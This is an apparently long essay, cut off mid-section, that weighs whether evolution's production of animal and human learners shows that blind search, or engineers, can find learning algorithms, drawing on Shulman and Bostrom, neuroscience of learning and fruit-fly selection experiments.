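# Biological evolution as evidence that blind search can find learning algorithms

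## The argument from evolution and the terms it uses

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more or less common in a population depending on how well the organisms that carry them survive and reproduce. Over about four billion years, it turned single cells into animals with nervous systems, many of which can learn. For example, rats remember which turn led to food, and children pick up language. Since the first years of electronic computing, some scientists and philosophers have treated this history as evidence about machines. They reason that a process without intelligence or foresight produced minds that learn, so such minds cannot be impossibly hard to find, and people, who have foresight, ought to be able to build them.

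This reasoning is appealing largely because it treats separate claims as one. Evolution did produce learners on one planet, but how likely that was, what resources it took, and whether researchers could do the same in a laboratory are further questions. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) showed that the argument depends heavily on the answers.

### Natural selection as a search

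Selection needs a population whose members differ, offspring that inherit some of the differences, and variants that leave unequal numbers of offspring. The variants that leave more offspring spread, and later mutations build on them instead of starting afresh. For example, a mutation that slightly sharpens an eye arises in an animal that already has an eye. This accumulation gives the process most of its power. These conditions are not specific to living things. According to *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued in 1983 that Darwinian selection will emerge wherever they hold.

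Evolution can be described as a search over genomes. Each genome is tested by an organism's life in some environment, and its score, which biologists call fitness, is roughly the number of offspring that survive to breed. The search is blind because mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, and selection acts only on the results. The outcome is still far from random, because selection keeps some mutations and discards others quite systematically.

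How far a blind search gets depends on the fitness landscape, which maps each possible genome to how well it does and places similar genomes next to each other. Selection can improve genomes step by step when small changes bring small gains that lead to larger ones. But if the one good genome is surrounded by neighbours that are all equally bad, selection can't guide the search towards it, and only a lucky mutation will find it.

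A learning algorithm is a procedure that uses a system's experience to improve its later behaviour. The outer search is evolution, which selects among learners over many generations. The inner learning is the faster process that takes place within each animal's lifetime. *A critique of pure learning*, which compares animal brains with artificial neural networks, notes that neuroscientists use the word "learning" only for what an animal takes from its own experience, and not for wiring that the genome lays down regardless, such as that of the retina. Only the genome passes from the outer search to the inner learning, and *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* describes it as a narrow channel, with little capacity compared with the circuits it has to specify.

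One can also call evolution itself a kind of learning. *Evolutionary Connectionism* points to formal models of selection and of learning that are mathematically equivalent. This similarity makes it easy to credit one process with what the other did. When people say that evolution found a learning algorithm, they mean the procedure an animal learns with, not what the animal goes on to learn.

A toy model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan shows how the two levels can help each other. *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law* gives a simplified version in which each genome is a string of 20 bits, exactly one string succeeds, and all the others do equally badly. A random string hits the target about once in a million tries (2^20 is 1,048,576), and selection cannot favor one failing string over another. This changes if each individual alters its own bits at random during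 its life and leaves more offspring if it ever reaches the target. The offspring inherit the original string, not the altered one. If a life allows two flips of one randomly chosen bit each, a string with one wrong bit succeeds one time in 20, a string with two wrong bits one time in 200, and a string further off never. Strings within two bits of the target now leave more offspring on average the closer they are to it. Longer lives, with more flips, extend this advantage to strings further away.

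However, every string in the model can learn from the outset, and selection only improves the starting point. In *What if eye...?*, a recent simulation of how vision evolved, an evolutionary algorithm varies the agents' eyes from generation to generation. Each agent learns a visual task by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward), using a learning rule that the researchers supplied. In both cases an outer search works with inner learners, but it doesn't have to find the learning algorithm, as the argument says evolution did.

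### What an existence proof shows

In this debate, an existence proof is a single real example showing that something is possible. Clune (2019) uses the phrase in *AI-GAs*, which urges researchers to build algorithms that would themselves produce general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as people or smarter. Clune calls this the one approach "we are certain can work" because it has already worked on Earth, where a very unintelligent algorithm, under the right conditions, produced the human mind starting from simple replicators.

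That much is hard to dispute, but an example of this kind doesn't show how probable the result was, what resources it took, or whether anyone with other means can repeat it. The Sun is an existence proof that nuclear fusion can supply steady energy, but it is of limited help to a power engineer, who lacks a star's gravity to hold the fuel together. Clune acknowledges that natural evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation", and treats it as an open scientific question how researchers, with the computation available to them, might capture what made evolution work.

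Some writers use evolution to argue for more than bare possibility. In the lecture slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treats evolution's success at solving a problem as an upper bound on the problem's difficulty. People search with theory, planning and foresight, so if those give a large speed-up, a problem that mutation and selection solved should be much easier for people than it was for evolution. Evolution's failure to produce something, however, is little evidence that engineers would find it hard, since fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation.

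The size of the bound depends on how many attempts one counts. If most planets with life produce intelligent learners, one planet's history is a fair measure of the search effort. If Earth is the only success among trillions of failures, the bound has to include those failures, and it may then be too loose to be useful.

### From Turing's child machine to Chalmers's two premises

People have compared evolution to the making of thinking machines for about as long as electronic computers have existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. At Turing's rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers could write that much in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. Turing wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and proposed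 programming the mind of a child and then educating it.

The first child machine would probably be poor. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. In Turing's comparison with evolution, the structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. Choosing among child machines is thus an outer search, and educating each one is inner learning. Turing hoped that the experimenter would be faster than evolution, partly because the survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and partly because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a mutation to fix it.

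This search uses foresight, so it is no longer blind. Turing also took only a method from evolution. He never argues in the paper that evolution's success means the experimenter will succeed too, and he admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for the prospect of thinking machines.

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) argued that anything too difficult for human technology to build should not have evolved either, and conversely, that designing the equal of something that evolved is "not an impossibly difficult task". He reasoned that evolution and engineering face the same constraint, because the number of arrangements to examine rises exponentially with the number of parts. Both can get around this by working in stages, assembling small units and then combining them into larger ones, so that the work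 grows only in proportion to the number of stages.

Moravec's favourite comparison was with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and people had mostly lacked engines with enough power for their weight. By the same analogy, computers lacked speed. He estimated that they were about a million times slower than the human nervous system and thought that electronics could close the gap in ten years.

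*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a page of notes that survives among the AI pioneer John McCarthy's computer files, criticizes a related paper. It expresses doubt that the ideas of the day would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. It also rejects the suggestion that neural networks must be a good design because animals have them, since "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". This is compatible with Moravec's main principle, because people might still be able to design everything that evolved. But it means that the design that evolved is weak evidence about which design is best or easiest. Another remark in the notes supports the optimists. Evolution apparently spent most of its two billion years on much simpler things, perhaps on cells that did not yet reproduce sexually,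 so the whole span overstates how long intelligence took to evolve.

Flight is limited evidence because people chose it as an example after it had worked out well, but it is instructive about one objection. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* describes how a sceptic about flying machines might once have argued that evolution needed billions of generations to make a bird, so inventors might have to breed flying machines in the same way, through repeated crashes. Engineers instead built aeroplanes by a route that no lineage of animals could have taken, and the amount of trial and error evolution needed to produce birds turned out to be a bad guide to how much the engineers would need.

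In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, which rules out outside help. The second is that if evolution can produce human intelligence, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. The rest of the argument depends on this second premise, which Turing had put forward as a hope. The usual support for it, found in the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, is that evolution is slow, random and erratic, so intelligent people with a plan should produce it much faster.

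### Shulman and Bostrom's two reconstructions

Shulman and Bostrom noticed that this premise covers two quite different thoughts. Engineers might succeed by whatever means they like, evolution having shown that the problem is tractable. Or they might succeed by running evolution again on a computer. The authors call the former the argument from problem difficulty, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
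2. If so, producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably manage it fairly soon.

It follows that engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long. This conclusion rests on the claim that it is not too difficult to search the space of possible algorithms for one that yields human-level intelligence on practical hardware.

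The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two premises and replaces the others with a premise about computing power. According to this argument, computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, as much selection as occurred in the relevant part of our evolutionary past. Genetic algorithms, programs that breed candidate solutions by mutation and selection, would then match some of evolution's results, including human-level intelligence.

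Both arguments assume that evolution produced human intelligence, which hardly anyone in this debate disputes, and that doing so was non-hard, which is more contested. Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the other, workable algorithms are rare, no smooth path exists, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence. In either case, anyone able to ask how hard it was will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion of evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Shulman's slides illustrate it with sonar. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we should expect to live on a planet without it, so finding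 it in bats and dolphins is evidence that it is not very hard to evolve. Finding intelligence on our planet does not provide the same evidence, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without it.

The objection removes the most obvious reason for thinking that intelligence was easy to evolve, but it does not show that intelligence was hard to evolve. The premise that it was easy then needs other support. Rival rules for reasoning from one's own existence differ greatly in how much support they give it. Evidence from the timing of evolution and from intelligent animals outside the human line is also relevant, as are mathematical results about what selection can find in a feasible number of generations.

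Someone who grants that intelligence evolved easily can still dispute the step from evolution to engineers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this step rests on optimism about human problem-solving, and that the evidence for such optimism has to come from outside biology. The step fails if we have too little confidence in engineers, but with enough confidence we could expect them to solve even problems that blind search had failed to solve, and the evidence from evolution would be unnecessary. Clune offers evidence from outside biology that in one field after another, and in computer vision since about 2012, systems that learn their own solutions have overtaken ones that people designed by hand. That is a good reason to expect progress, and it would be equally good if nobody knew how brains had come about. The doubts in McCarthy's files about whether the available ideas were adequate, whatever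 the hardware, also apply to this step.

Shulman and Bostrom grant the last premise of the problem-difficulty argument, which moves from "not extremely difficult" to "fairly soon". That step is loose, since a problem can be far from extremely difficult and still take researchers several generations to solve.

The main objection to the argument from evolutionary algorithms is that the search would take too much computing power. Shulman and Bostrom judged that simply re-running the evolution of nervous systems would remain out of reach even after another century of steady growth in computing power, so feasibility depended on how much waste a cleverer search could eliminate. Evolution also tested organisms in the physical world, whereas a programmer may need additional computing power to simulate a realistic environment. The premise about computing power also depends on the premise about how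 hard intelligence is to evolve, because if it evolved on Earth only by rare luck, a faithful re-run would have to cover vast numbers of planets where it did not. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects instead that engineers are more likely to write the learning algorithm themselves than to leave it to an outer search, in which case the argument describes a method that nobody will use.

### Three conclusions of different strength

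People who appeal to evolution may be arguing that blind search can find some learning algorithm, that it can find a human-level learner, or that engineers can soon do either. These claims need different evidence, but writers often switch between them without saying so.

A single animal that learns is enough to establish that evolution can find some learner. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus, after much probing and several retreats to its lair, works out how to pull the cork from a bowl with a lobster inside. No observation selection effect can undermine such a demonstration. Octopuses are also outside the lineage that led to humans, so their abilities support the further claim that evolution finds capable learners fairly easily, at least once nervous systems exist.

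Octopuses and crows are much weaker evidence for the claim about human-level learners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that these animals may run on algorithms that do not scale, much as the methods that make a chess program superhuman at chess do not carry over easily to other tasks. Humans are the only surviving example of a human-level learner. They show that blind search can produce one, but they are almost no evidence of how likely it is to do so, because we would not be here to observe a failure.

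The claim about engineers depends on facts about budgets and methods that fossils and living animals can't supply. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* overlooks this gap. It notes that the brain arose with no designer, reward model or training pipeline, then says that evolution works on digital substrates "with the same creative force as on biological ones". That may be true, but only experiments in software could show it. Such experiments can also succeed without telling us anything about Earth. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) used an automated method to discover a learning rule, which is direct evidence that engineers can find learners by search. That result would stand even if brains had evolved only through extraordinary luck. Engineers could also build a human-level learner in that case, and the argument from evolution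 would then have a true conclusion but a false premise.

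## The learning abilities that evolution produced

Neuroscientists understand the simplest forms of animal learning far better than those behind human intelligence. The evidence about what evolution found is therefore much stronger for simple learners than for human-level ones.

### Habituation, sensitization and conditioning

In habituation, an animal responds less to a harmless stimulus as the stimulus repeats. The sea slug *Aplysia*, for instance, pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a small spout nearby, but pulls it in less as harmless touches continue. Eric Kandel and colleagues traced much of this change to synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. With repetition, the sensory neurons that detect the touch release less transmitter, the chemical that carries the signal, onto the motor neurons that move the gill.

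Sensitization has the opposite effect. After a shock to the tail, even a light touch makes the slug withdraw strongly. The shock causes other neurons to release serotonin onto the endings of the sensory neurons, where it activates an enzyme that makes a messenger molecule, cyclic AMP. Cyclic AMP sets off reactions that close some of the cell's potassium channels. Each nerve impulse then lets in more calcium, so the ending releases more transmitter.

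Both processes only turn an existing reflex up or down. In associative conditioning, the animal learns that one event predicts another. Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* describes a test for fruit flies. An experimenter puts about 50 flies in a tube and pipes in an odour for 30 seconds, while a machine shakes the tube violently for one second every five seconds. The flies then get clean air, followed by a different odour without shaking. When they later choose between the two odours in a T-shaped maze, those that have learned avoid the one that came with the shaking. This is classical (Pavlovian) conditioning, because the shaking comes whatever the flies do. In operant conditioning, the animal learns from the results of its own actions, as when a rat learns to press a lever for food.

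Slugs and flies use some of the same chemistry. Iturralde (2018), in *Transcriptomics of learning*, recounts how researchers found mutant flies that learned poorly and traced their defects to cyclic AMP. Flies with the *dunce* mutation lack an enzyme that breaks the molecule down, and *rutabaga* flies lack one that makes it. The *rutabaga* enzyme is most active when calcium and dopamine arrive together. Calcium enters a neuron when an odour makes it fire, and other neurons release dopamine in response to the punishment. As a result, the synapses that change most are the ones the odour was activating when the punishment came. In this respect, associative learning looks like a fairly small modification of sensitization, and selection is good at finding small modifications. But we can't tell from living animals which of the two arose first.

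### Spike timing

Neuroscientists have also looked for general rules that govern how a synapse changes. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection grows stronger when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire. In the 1990s experimenters found that the order of firing matters, down to hundredths of a second. They call the effect spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a spike being a single nerve impulse. If Δt is the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's spike, the usual formula for the change in the connection's strength, or weight, is:

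Δw = A₊ · e^(−Δt/τ₊) when Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ · e^(Δt/τ₋) when Δt < 0

A₊ and A₋ set the size of the largest changes, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the spikes move apart in time. Suppose A₊ and A₋ are both 1% of the current weight and both time constants are 20 milliseconds. If the sending neuron fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving one, the connection strengthens by about 0.6%. If it fires 40 milliseconds before, the connection strengthens by about 0.14%. If it fires 10 milliseconds after, its spike cannot have helped cause the other, and the connection weakens by about 0.6%. Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo measured a curve of roughly this shape in 1998, in rat neurons grown in a dish. Most of the effect occurred when the two spikes were within about 20 milliseconds of each other.

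Every term in this formula is available at the synapse. A genome can therefore install the rule everywhere by specifying a modest set of proteins, without any information about what the animal will need to learn.

The formula summarizes certain experiments, and the results vary with the firing rate, the type of cell and the position of the synapse. In one brain structure of electric fish, the signs are reversed. A more basic limitation is that the formula has no term for whether the outcome was good for the animal, so on its own it strengthens whatever sequences happen to occur. Many theorists therefore add a third factor, a chemical signal such as dopamine. Well-timed spikes leave a temporary mark on the synapse, and the weight changes only if the signal arrives soon afterwards. Sho Yagishita and colleagues found something like this in mouse brain tissue in 2014. Dopamine enlarged the receiving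 side of a synapse only if it came within about two seconds of the activity there.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

The dopamine signal is probably the closest known match between a brain and a learning algorithm that engineers wrote down. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired at the light instead of the juice. If no juice followed the light, their firing dropped below its normal level when the juice was due.

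Pure reward detectors would not behave like this, but the pattern fits a method called temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed for machines. The learner keeps an estimate V of how much reward will follow each situation. At each step it computes a prediction error δ and corrects the estimate by a fraction α of that error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

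Here r is the reward that has just arrived, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. For example, suppose the juice is worth 1, α is 0.5, γ is 1, and each trial ends with the juice. The light comes on without warning, so the value of the moment before it stays at zero.

| Trial | Value of the light before the trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
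| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The error moves from the juice to the light, as the monkeys' dopamine response did. If the experimenter now withholds the juice, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which corresponds to the dip.

The same equations explain an older finding, blocking. If an animal already knows that a light predicts food and an experimenter adds a tone, the animal learns little about the tone, because the food is no surprise and the error is close to zero. Even honeybees show blocking, according to Hollis and Guillette's *Associative Learning in Insects*. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats when the expected reward arrived, and the rats did learn about the added cue. This is better evidence than recordings alone,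 because it shows that the dopamine signal can cause learning.

Researchers still dispute how complete the account is. Dopamine neurons also respond to novelty and movement, and in 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine release better fits a different algorithm, which works backwards from a reward to its likely causes. Sutton and Barto also drew heavily on experiments with animals, so the match should not be treated as two independent discoveries of one method.

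Temporal-difference learning also needs a source for the reward r. Nolfi and Floreano (1999) explain in *Learning and Evolution* that natural selection works with only a fitness score for each individual, while the individual receives sensory feedback throughout its life. That feedback indicates only very indirectly how well the animal is doing. Evolution therefore had to find ways of turning sensations into rewards, as well as a rule for learning from those rewards. If an animal found bitter poisons delicious, a better learning rule would harm it by making it better at seeking them out.

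### Credit assignment in deep networks

When a fly learns to avoid an odour, the important changes happen mostly in one layer of synapses, each of which has a fairly direct effect on what the fly does. In a mammal's cortex, by contrast, a signal may pass through many stages between the eye and the hand. If the hand reaches for the wrong thing, the credit assignment problem is to determine which of the billions of synapses along the way should change, and in which direction.

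One crude solution is to broadcast the same reward signal to every synapse. Each synapse varies a little at random, and variations that coincide with good results persist. This works in principle, but it is slow because the effect of any one synapse is hard to detect among the effects of all the others. The number of trials needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of synapses.

Artificial neural networks use backpropagation instead. The program compares the network's output with the desired output, then works backwards layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to compute a correction for every connection in a single pass. It is hard to see how neurons could do exactly this. The error has to travel back through connections with the same strengths as the forward ones, but synapses carry signals one way, and no obvious mechanism keeps a separate return path matched to the forward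 one. The network also has to keep the error signals separate from its ordinary activity. Francis Crick raised objections of this kind in 1989.

Some of backpropagation's requirements are less strict than they seemed. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network can learn when error signals return through fixed random connections, because the forward connections gradually adjust until the random feedback becomes useful. But in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that this and similar methods performed much worse than backpropagation on difficult image recognition. In some other models, neurons settle into a balance between incoming signals and feedback before any weights change. In others, a separate part of each cell carries the error signals. Several of these models approximate backpropagation quite well in simulation.

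Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and others have argued that the cortex probably does something in this family, in which feedback connections push activity towards better answers and synapses change according to the difference. A sceptic can reply that nobody has observed a brain computing such corrections across many layers, and that good inborn wiring may reduce the need for deep credit assignment. People learn well, so evolution found some arrangement that is good enough, but it may never have found backpropagation. This uncertainty is a problem for the argument from evolution, because without knowing what the arrangement is, one can't tell how complicated it is or how much luck it took to find.

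### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and carries at most two bits, so the genome holds at most about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, a range that *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses. Even if the whole genome described only synapses, and each synapse needed only one bit, describing them all would take more than 15,000 times as many bits as the genome can hold.

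One bit per synapse is also far too low an estimate. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out that specifying one target among the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits. At 37 bits per synapse, the genome is too small by a factor of nearly a million. Very small animals don't have this problem. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and a list of which neuron connects to which would fit in about 15 kilobytes, a tiny part of the worm's genome.

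A human genome must therefore contain rules for building a brain, and selection could act only on those rules. A rule such as "cells of this type send branches to nearby cells of that type" takes few bits and can create billions of connections. The learning rules are also compact, since one set of molecules serves every synapse of a given kind. A mutation changes a growth rule or a learning rule, so it usually affects a great many connections in a human brain rather than just one.

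Zador, Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much can pass through such a channel in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They gave each neuron in an artificial network a short label, and had a much smaller network, the "genome", take the labels of two neurons and output the weight of the connection between them. The small network had too few parameters to store all the weights, so it had to capture regularities in them. They compressed several standard networks by several orders of magnitude. The rebuilt networks could perform nearly as well as the fully trained originals before any further training, and on harder problems the compression also helped them learn new tasks.

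That result makes it more plausible that a small genome can hold a lot of useful ability. It does not show that blind search would find the right small genome, because the networks were trained with gradients, which provide far more guidance than mutation and selection do.

The shortage of space in the genome also doesn't prove that learning supplies the missing information. Growth rules can specify many connections without any experience, and some of the fine detail may be random and harmless. Learning is one way to supply it, and Nolfi and Floreano list among the benefits of learning that a short genome can produce a complex animal if the animal takes some of the missing information from its surroundings.

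Cotra's study contains two very different estimates of the size of what evolution had to find. One scenario extrapolates from existing neural networks and gives a powerful AI system about 3 × 10^14 adjustable numbers, close to the number of synapses in a brain. Another assumes that such a system needs only about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, which is fewer by a factor of roughly 400,000. The lower figure seems to me to need an extra assumption, because a compact set of rules still has to produce a large brain before it can do anything.

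### How much of behaviour is learned

Zador also argued from the genome's role that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome lays down, and that learning contributes less than AI researchers tend to assume. If he is right, brains are weaker evidence that general learning algorithms work. Spiders hatch ready to hunt, and foals stand within hours of birth. Mery (2003) notes in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* that insects that lay their eggs on a particular plant have usually never met their parents or offspring. They have therefore had little chance to learn where the eggs should go.

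Inborn structure also shapes what animals learn. In a 1966 experiment, John Garcia and Robert Koelling found that rats learned to avoid a sweet drink if it was followed by sickness, but not if it was followed by an electric shock to the feet. Rats more readily associate lights and sounds with shock than with sickness. This makes sense for an animal whose stomach trouble usually comes from something it ate. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of animals that are active soon after birth or hatching, reports that some birds learn more readily to try a new place after finding food than to return to the same one. Biologists call such biases prepared learning.

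Animals can learn more than small adjustments to their instincts. Birds in laboratories learn to peck at geometric shapes for food, which no wild ancestor needed to do. Kawecki mentions riding bicycles, playing bridge and solving differential equations as human skills that cannot have helped anyone survive in the Pleistocene, so the capacity to learn them must be a by-product of selection for something else. Evolution did find general learning, at least in people, but it also produced a body of inherited structure, and nobody knows how well the learning rules would work without that structure. If children learn quickly because their brains start out well arranged, then part of what looks like a powerful learning algorithm is structure that evolution had already produced.

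### When learning pays

Selection does not favour learning everywhere. A learner performs badly while learning, may learn the wrong thing, and has to maintain the tissue that learning requires. By Kawecki's figures, the human brain is about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. But learning can also help an animal grow. Hollis and Guillette describe an experiment in which some grasshoppers could use taste, colour and place to find the better of two foods, while others had only random cues. The grasshoppers with reliable cues put on 15% more fat and finished their last juvenile stage 7% sooner.

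People often say that learning pays when the environment changes. That is only half of the condition, because experience must also be a good guide to what comes next. Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens separated the two in a model that Hollis and Guillette summarize. A simple version goes as follows. Let p be the chance that the best fixed behaviour is right, q the chance that what the animal has learned is right, and c the cost of learning on the same scale. Learning pays when:

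q − c > p

Suppose that one of two fruits is the better place for eggs in 60% of generations, that a fly's early experience identifies the better one 90% of the time, and that learning has drawbacks equivalent to choosing correctly 10 percentage points less often. A fly that learns then scores 80, and a fly that always chooses the more reliable fruit scores 60. If that fruit is better in 95% of generations, the fly that always chooses it scores higher than the learner. It also scores higher if the fruit is better in 60% of generations but experience is right only 65% of the time, because the learner then scores 55.

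*Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009) reports a test of this idea. Dunlap kept fruit flies for 30 generations in environments that differed in how reliable experience was and how often the best choice stayed the same. Whether the flies evolved to learn depended on both factors together, as the model predicts. A later review, *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2016), adds that one should also count opportunity costs, meaning what the animal could have gained in the time it spent learning.

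One result fits less neatly. Mery found that flies evolved better learning even when the same fruit was the right choice in every generation, where a fixed preference ought to be enough. A likely reason is that the flies did not start with a strong preference for the right fruit. Learning helped them while their inherited preference was still catching up. Whether learning pays thus depends on the habits a population already has, and not only on the ideal habit. (Learning can also speed up or slow down the evolution of the inherited preference; the speeding up is known as the Baldwin effect.)

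Hollis and Guillette object to the whole approach. They think that simple associative learning comes with having a nervous system, so models like Dunlap and Stephens's actually describe when selection suppresses it. If they are right, evolution needed little further search to get from neurons to simple learning, and such learning should not count as a separate achievement. Their main evidence is that researchers keep finding associative learning in insects, including antlion larvae, which wait for prey to come to them and seemed very unlikely learners. But their survey lists no studies for several orders of insects, including mayflies, termites and earwigs. It also contains little on the harder kinds of learning, where Hollis and Guillette themselves suggest the real differences between insects lie.

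### Breeding better learners

In an experiment published in 2002, Mery and Kawecki directly observed selection improving learning. They kept eight selected and eight control populations of fruit flies, with about 150 adults in each generation. The flies could lay their eggs on jelly made from either orange or pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one of the jellies offered to the selected flies contained quinine, which tastes bitter to them. The experimenters then offered fresh dishes without quinine for two more three-hour periods. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last period on the fruit that had not been bitter.

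The bitter fruit alternated from one generation to the next, so a fixed preference for either fruit was right only half the time, while the taste in the first period was always a correct guide. Control flies went through the same routine without quinine.

At the start, the flies showed no sign of remembering which fruit had been bitter. From about generation 15, the selected populations consistently laid more of their eggs on the correct fruit than the controls did. Mery estimates that by generation 23 their learning gave them a 15% fitness advantage under these conditions. The experiment ran for 51 generations, but most of the improvement came in the first 20.

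In later tests, the selected flies shifted their preference after one 45-minute exposure to the bitter fruit. The control flies needed three exposures to learn to avoid pineapple and five to avoid orange. The selected flies still remembered three hours after training, but the controls forgot within two. With enough training, the controls reached the same level, so selection had made the flies learn faster and remember longer without raising the maximum they could reach. This fits the view in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* that many differences between species in how fast they learn and how long they remember come from different settings of the same associative mechanism.

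The selected flies learned better with apple and tomato as well as with orange and pineapple. Kawecki reports that they also did better in the test with odours and shaking, which involves a different behaviour and a different kind of punishment.

These results are striking for such a small search, since each population contained at most about 7,650 adults across all 51 generations. But the search started with flies that could already learn, and it mostly sorted genetic differences already present in the 2,000 wild flies that founded the stock. It shows that selection can quickly improve an existing learning algorithm, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard it was to find one in the first place.

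In a 2014 study, Dunlap and Stephens used similar methods to breed specialists. They paired quinine with colours or with odours and varied how reliable each pairing was. After 40 generations, flies from populations where odour was the reliable cue learned better about odours than colours, and flies from populations where colour was reliable did the reverse. Selection in the laboratory had thus produced the kind of bias that Garcia and Koelling found in rats.

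Selection can quickly improve learning in other insects too. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* describes a parasitic wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae. Researchers let females lay against a yellow or a blue background, tested them a day later, and bred only from those that chose the colour they had trained on. Associative learning improved in all four selected lines within ten generations.

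Selection for better learning sometimes fails. Kawecki mentions an unsuccessful effort to breed flies that were better at avoiding an odour paired with mechanical shock. In *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, selection for maze performance changed how the flies climbed but not how well they learned, even though they met the experimenters' criterion.

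Kawecki argues that flies had not already evolved better learning in the wild because its drawbacks outweigh its benefits there. When food was scarce and larvae had to compete with a standard strain, those from the lines selected for learning made up about 55% of the survivors, while control larvae made up about 80%. Selected females also lived 15% less long than controls, and selected males 10% less. Conversely, Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning Ability and Longevity* that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young. Wild flies hardly ever reach old age, so a shorter lifespan may matter little to them, but larvae often have to compete for food. The learning abilities of wild flies therefore reflect a trade-off, and are well short of the best that selection could have produced.

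## How natural selection searches without foresight

Mery and Kawecki bred flies that learned better by choosing which eggs would found the next generation, but they did not choose which genetic differences the flies carried. In natural selection, no one chooses the genetic differences either, and differences in survival and reproduction take the place of the experimenters' choice of eggs.

### What is blind and what is not

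The search is blind in the sense that a mutation's usefulness does not make it more likely to occur. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested this with bacteria and a virus that kills them. They grew many small cultures separately, then spread each on a plate covered with the virus, where only resistant bacteria could form colonies. If contact with the virus caused the resistance mutations, every culture should have produced a similar number of colonies. In one set of 20 cultures, 11 produced none and one produced 107. The best explanation is that the mutations had already arisen by chance while the cultures were growing, and that a mutation early in a culture's growth left many resistant descendants.

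Mutations can be blind in this sense without being equally likely. Some positions in human DNA mutate about ten times as often as others, and many bacteria mutate faster under stress. But a faster rate only produces more mutations, most of them useless or harmful.

The effects of mutations on the body are more uneven still. *Development and selective grain make plasticity 'take the lead' in adaptive evolution* explains that undirected genetic changes affect the body through development, the process that builds a body from a genome, and that development produces some variants much more often than others. For example, mutations that lengthen both arms are fairly common, but mutations that lengthen only the left arm are very rare.

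A variant's effects influence how many copies of it remain, so selection is not blind. But it is short-sighted. A change that reduces the number of offspring now tends to disappear, even if it would have made a great improvement possible a thousand generations later. Selection is also unreliable. In a large population, a new mutation that raises the number of offspring by 1% has only about a 2% chance of spreading to every member. Otherwise, it dies out while it is still rare.

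### Cumulative selection

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Dawkins used a line from *Hamlet* to show how much accumulating small successes matters. "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL" has 28 characters, each one of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27^28, or about 10^40, possible strings of that length. A computer generating ten million random strings a second since the universe began would have tried fewer than 10^25 of them.

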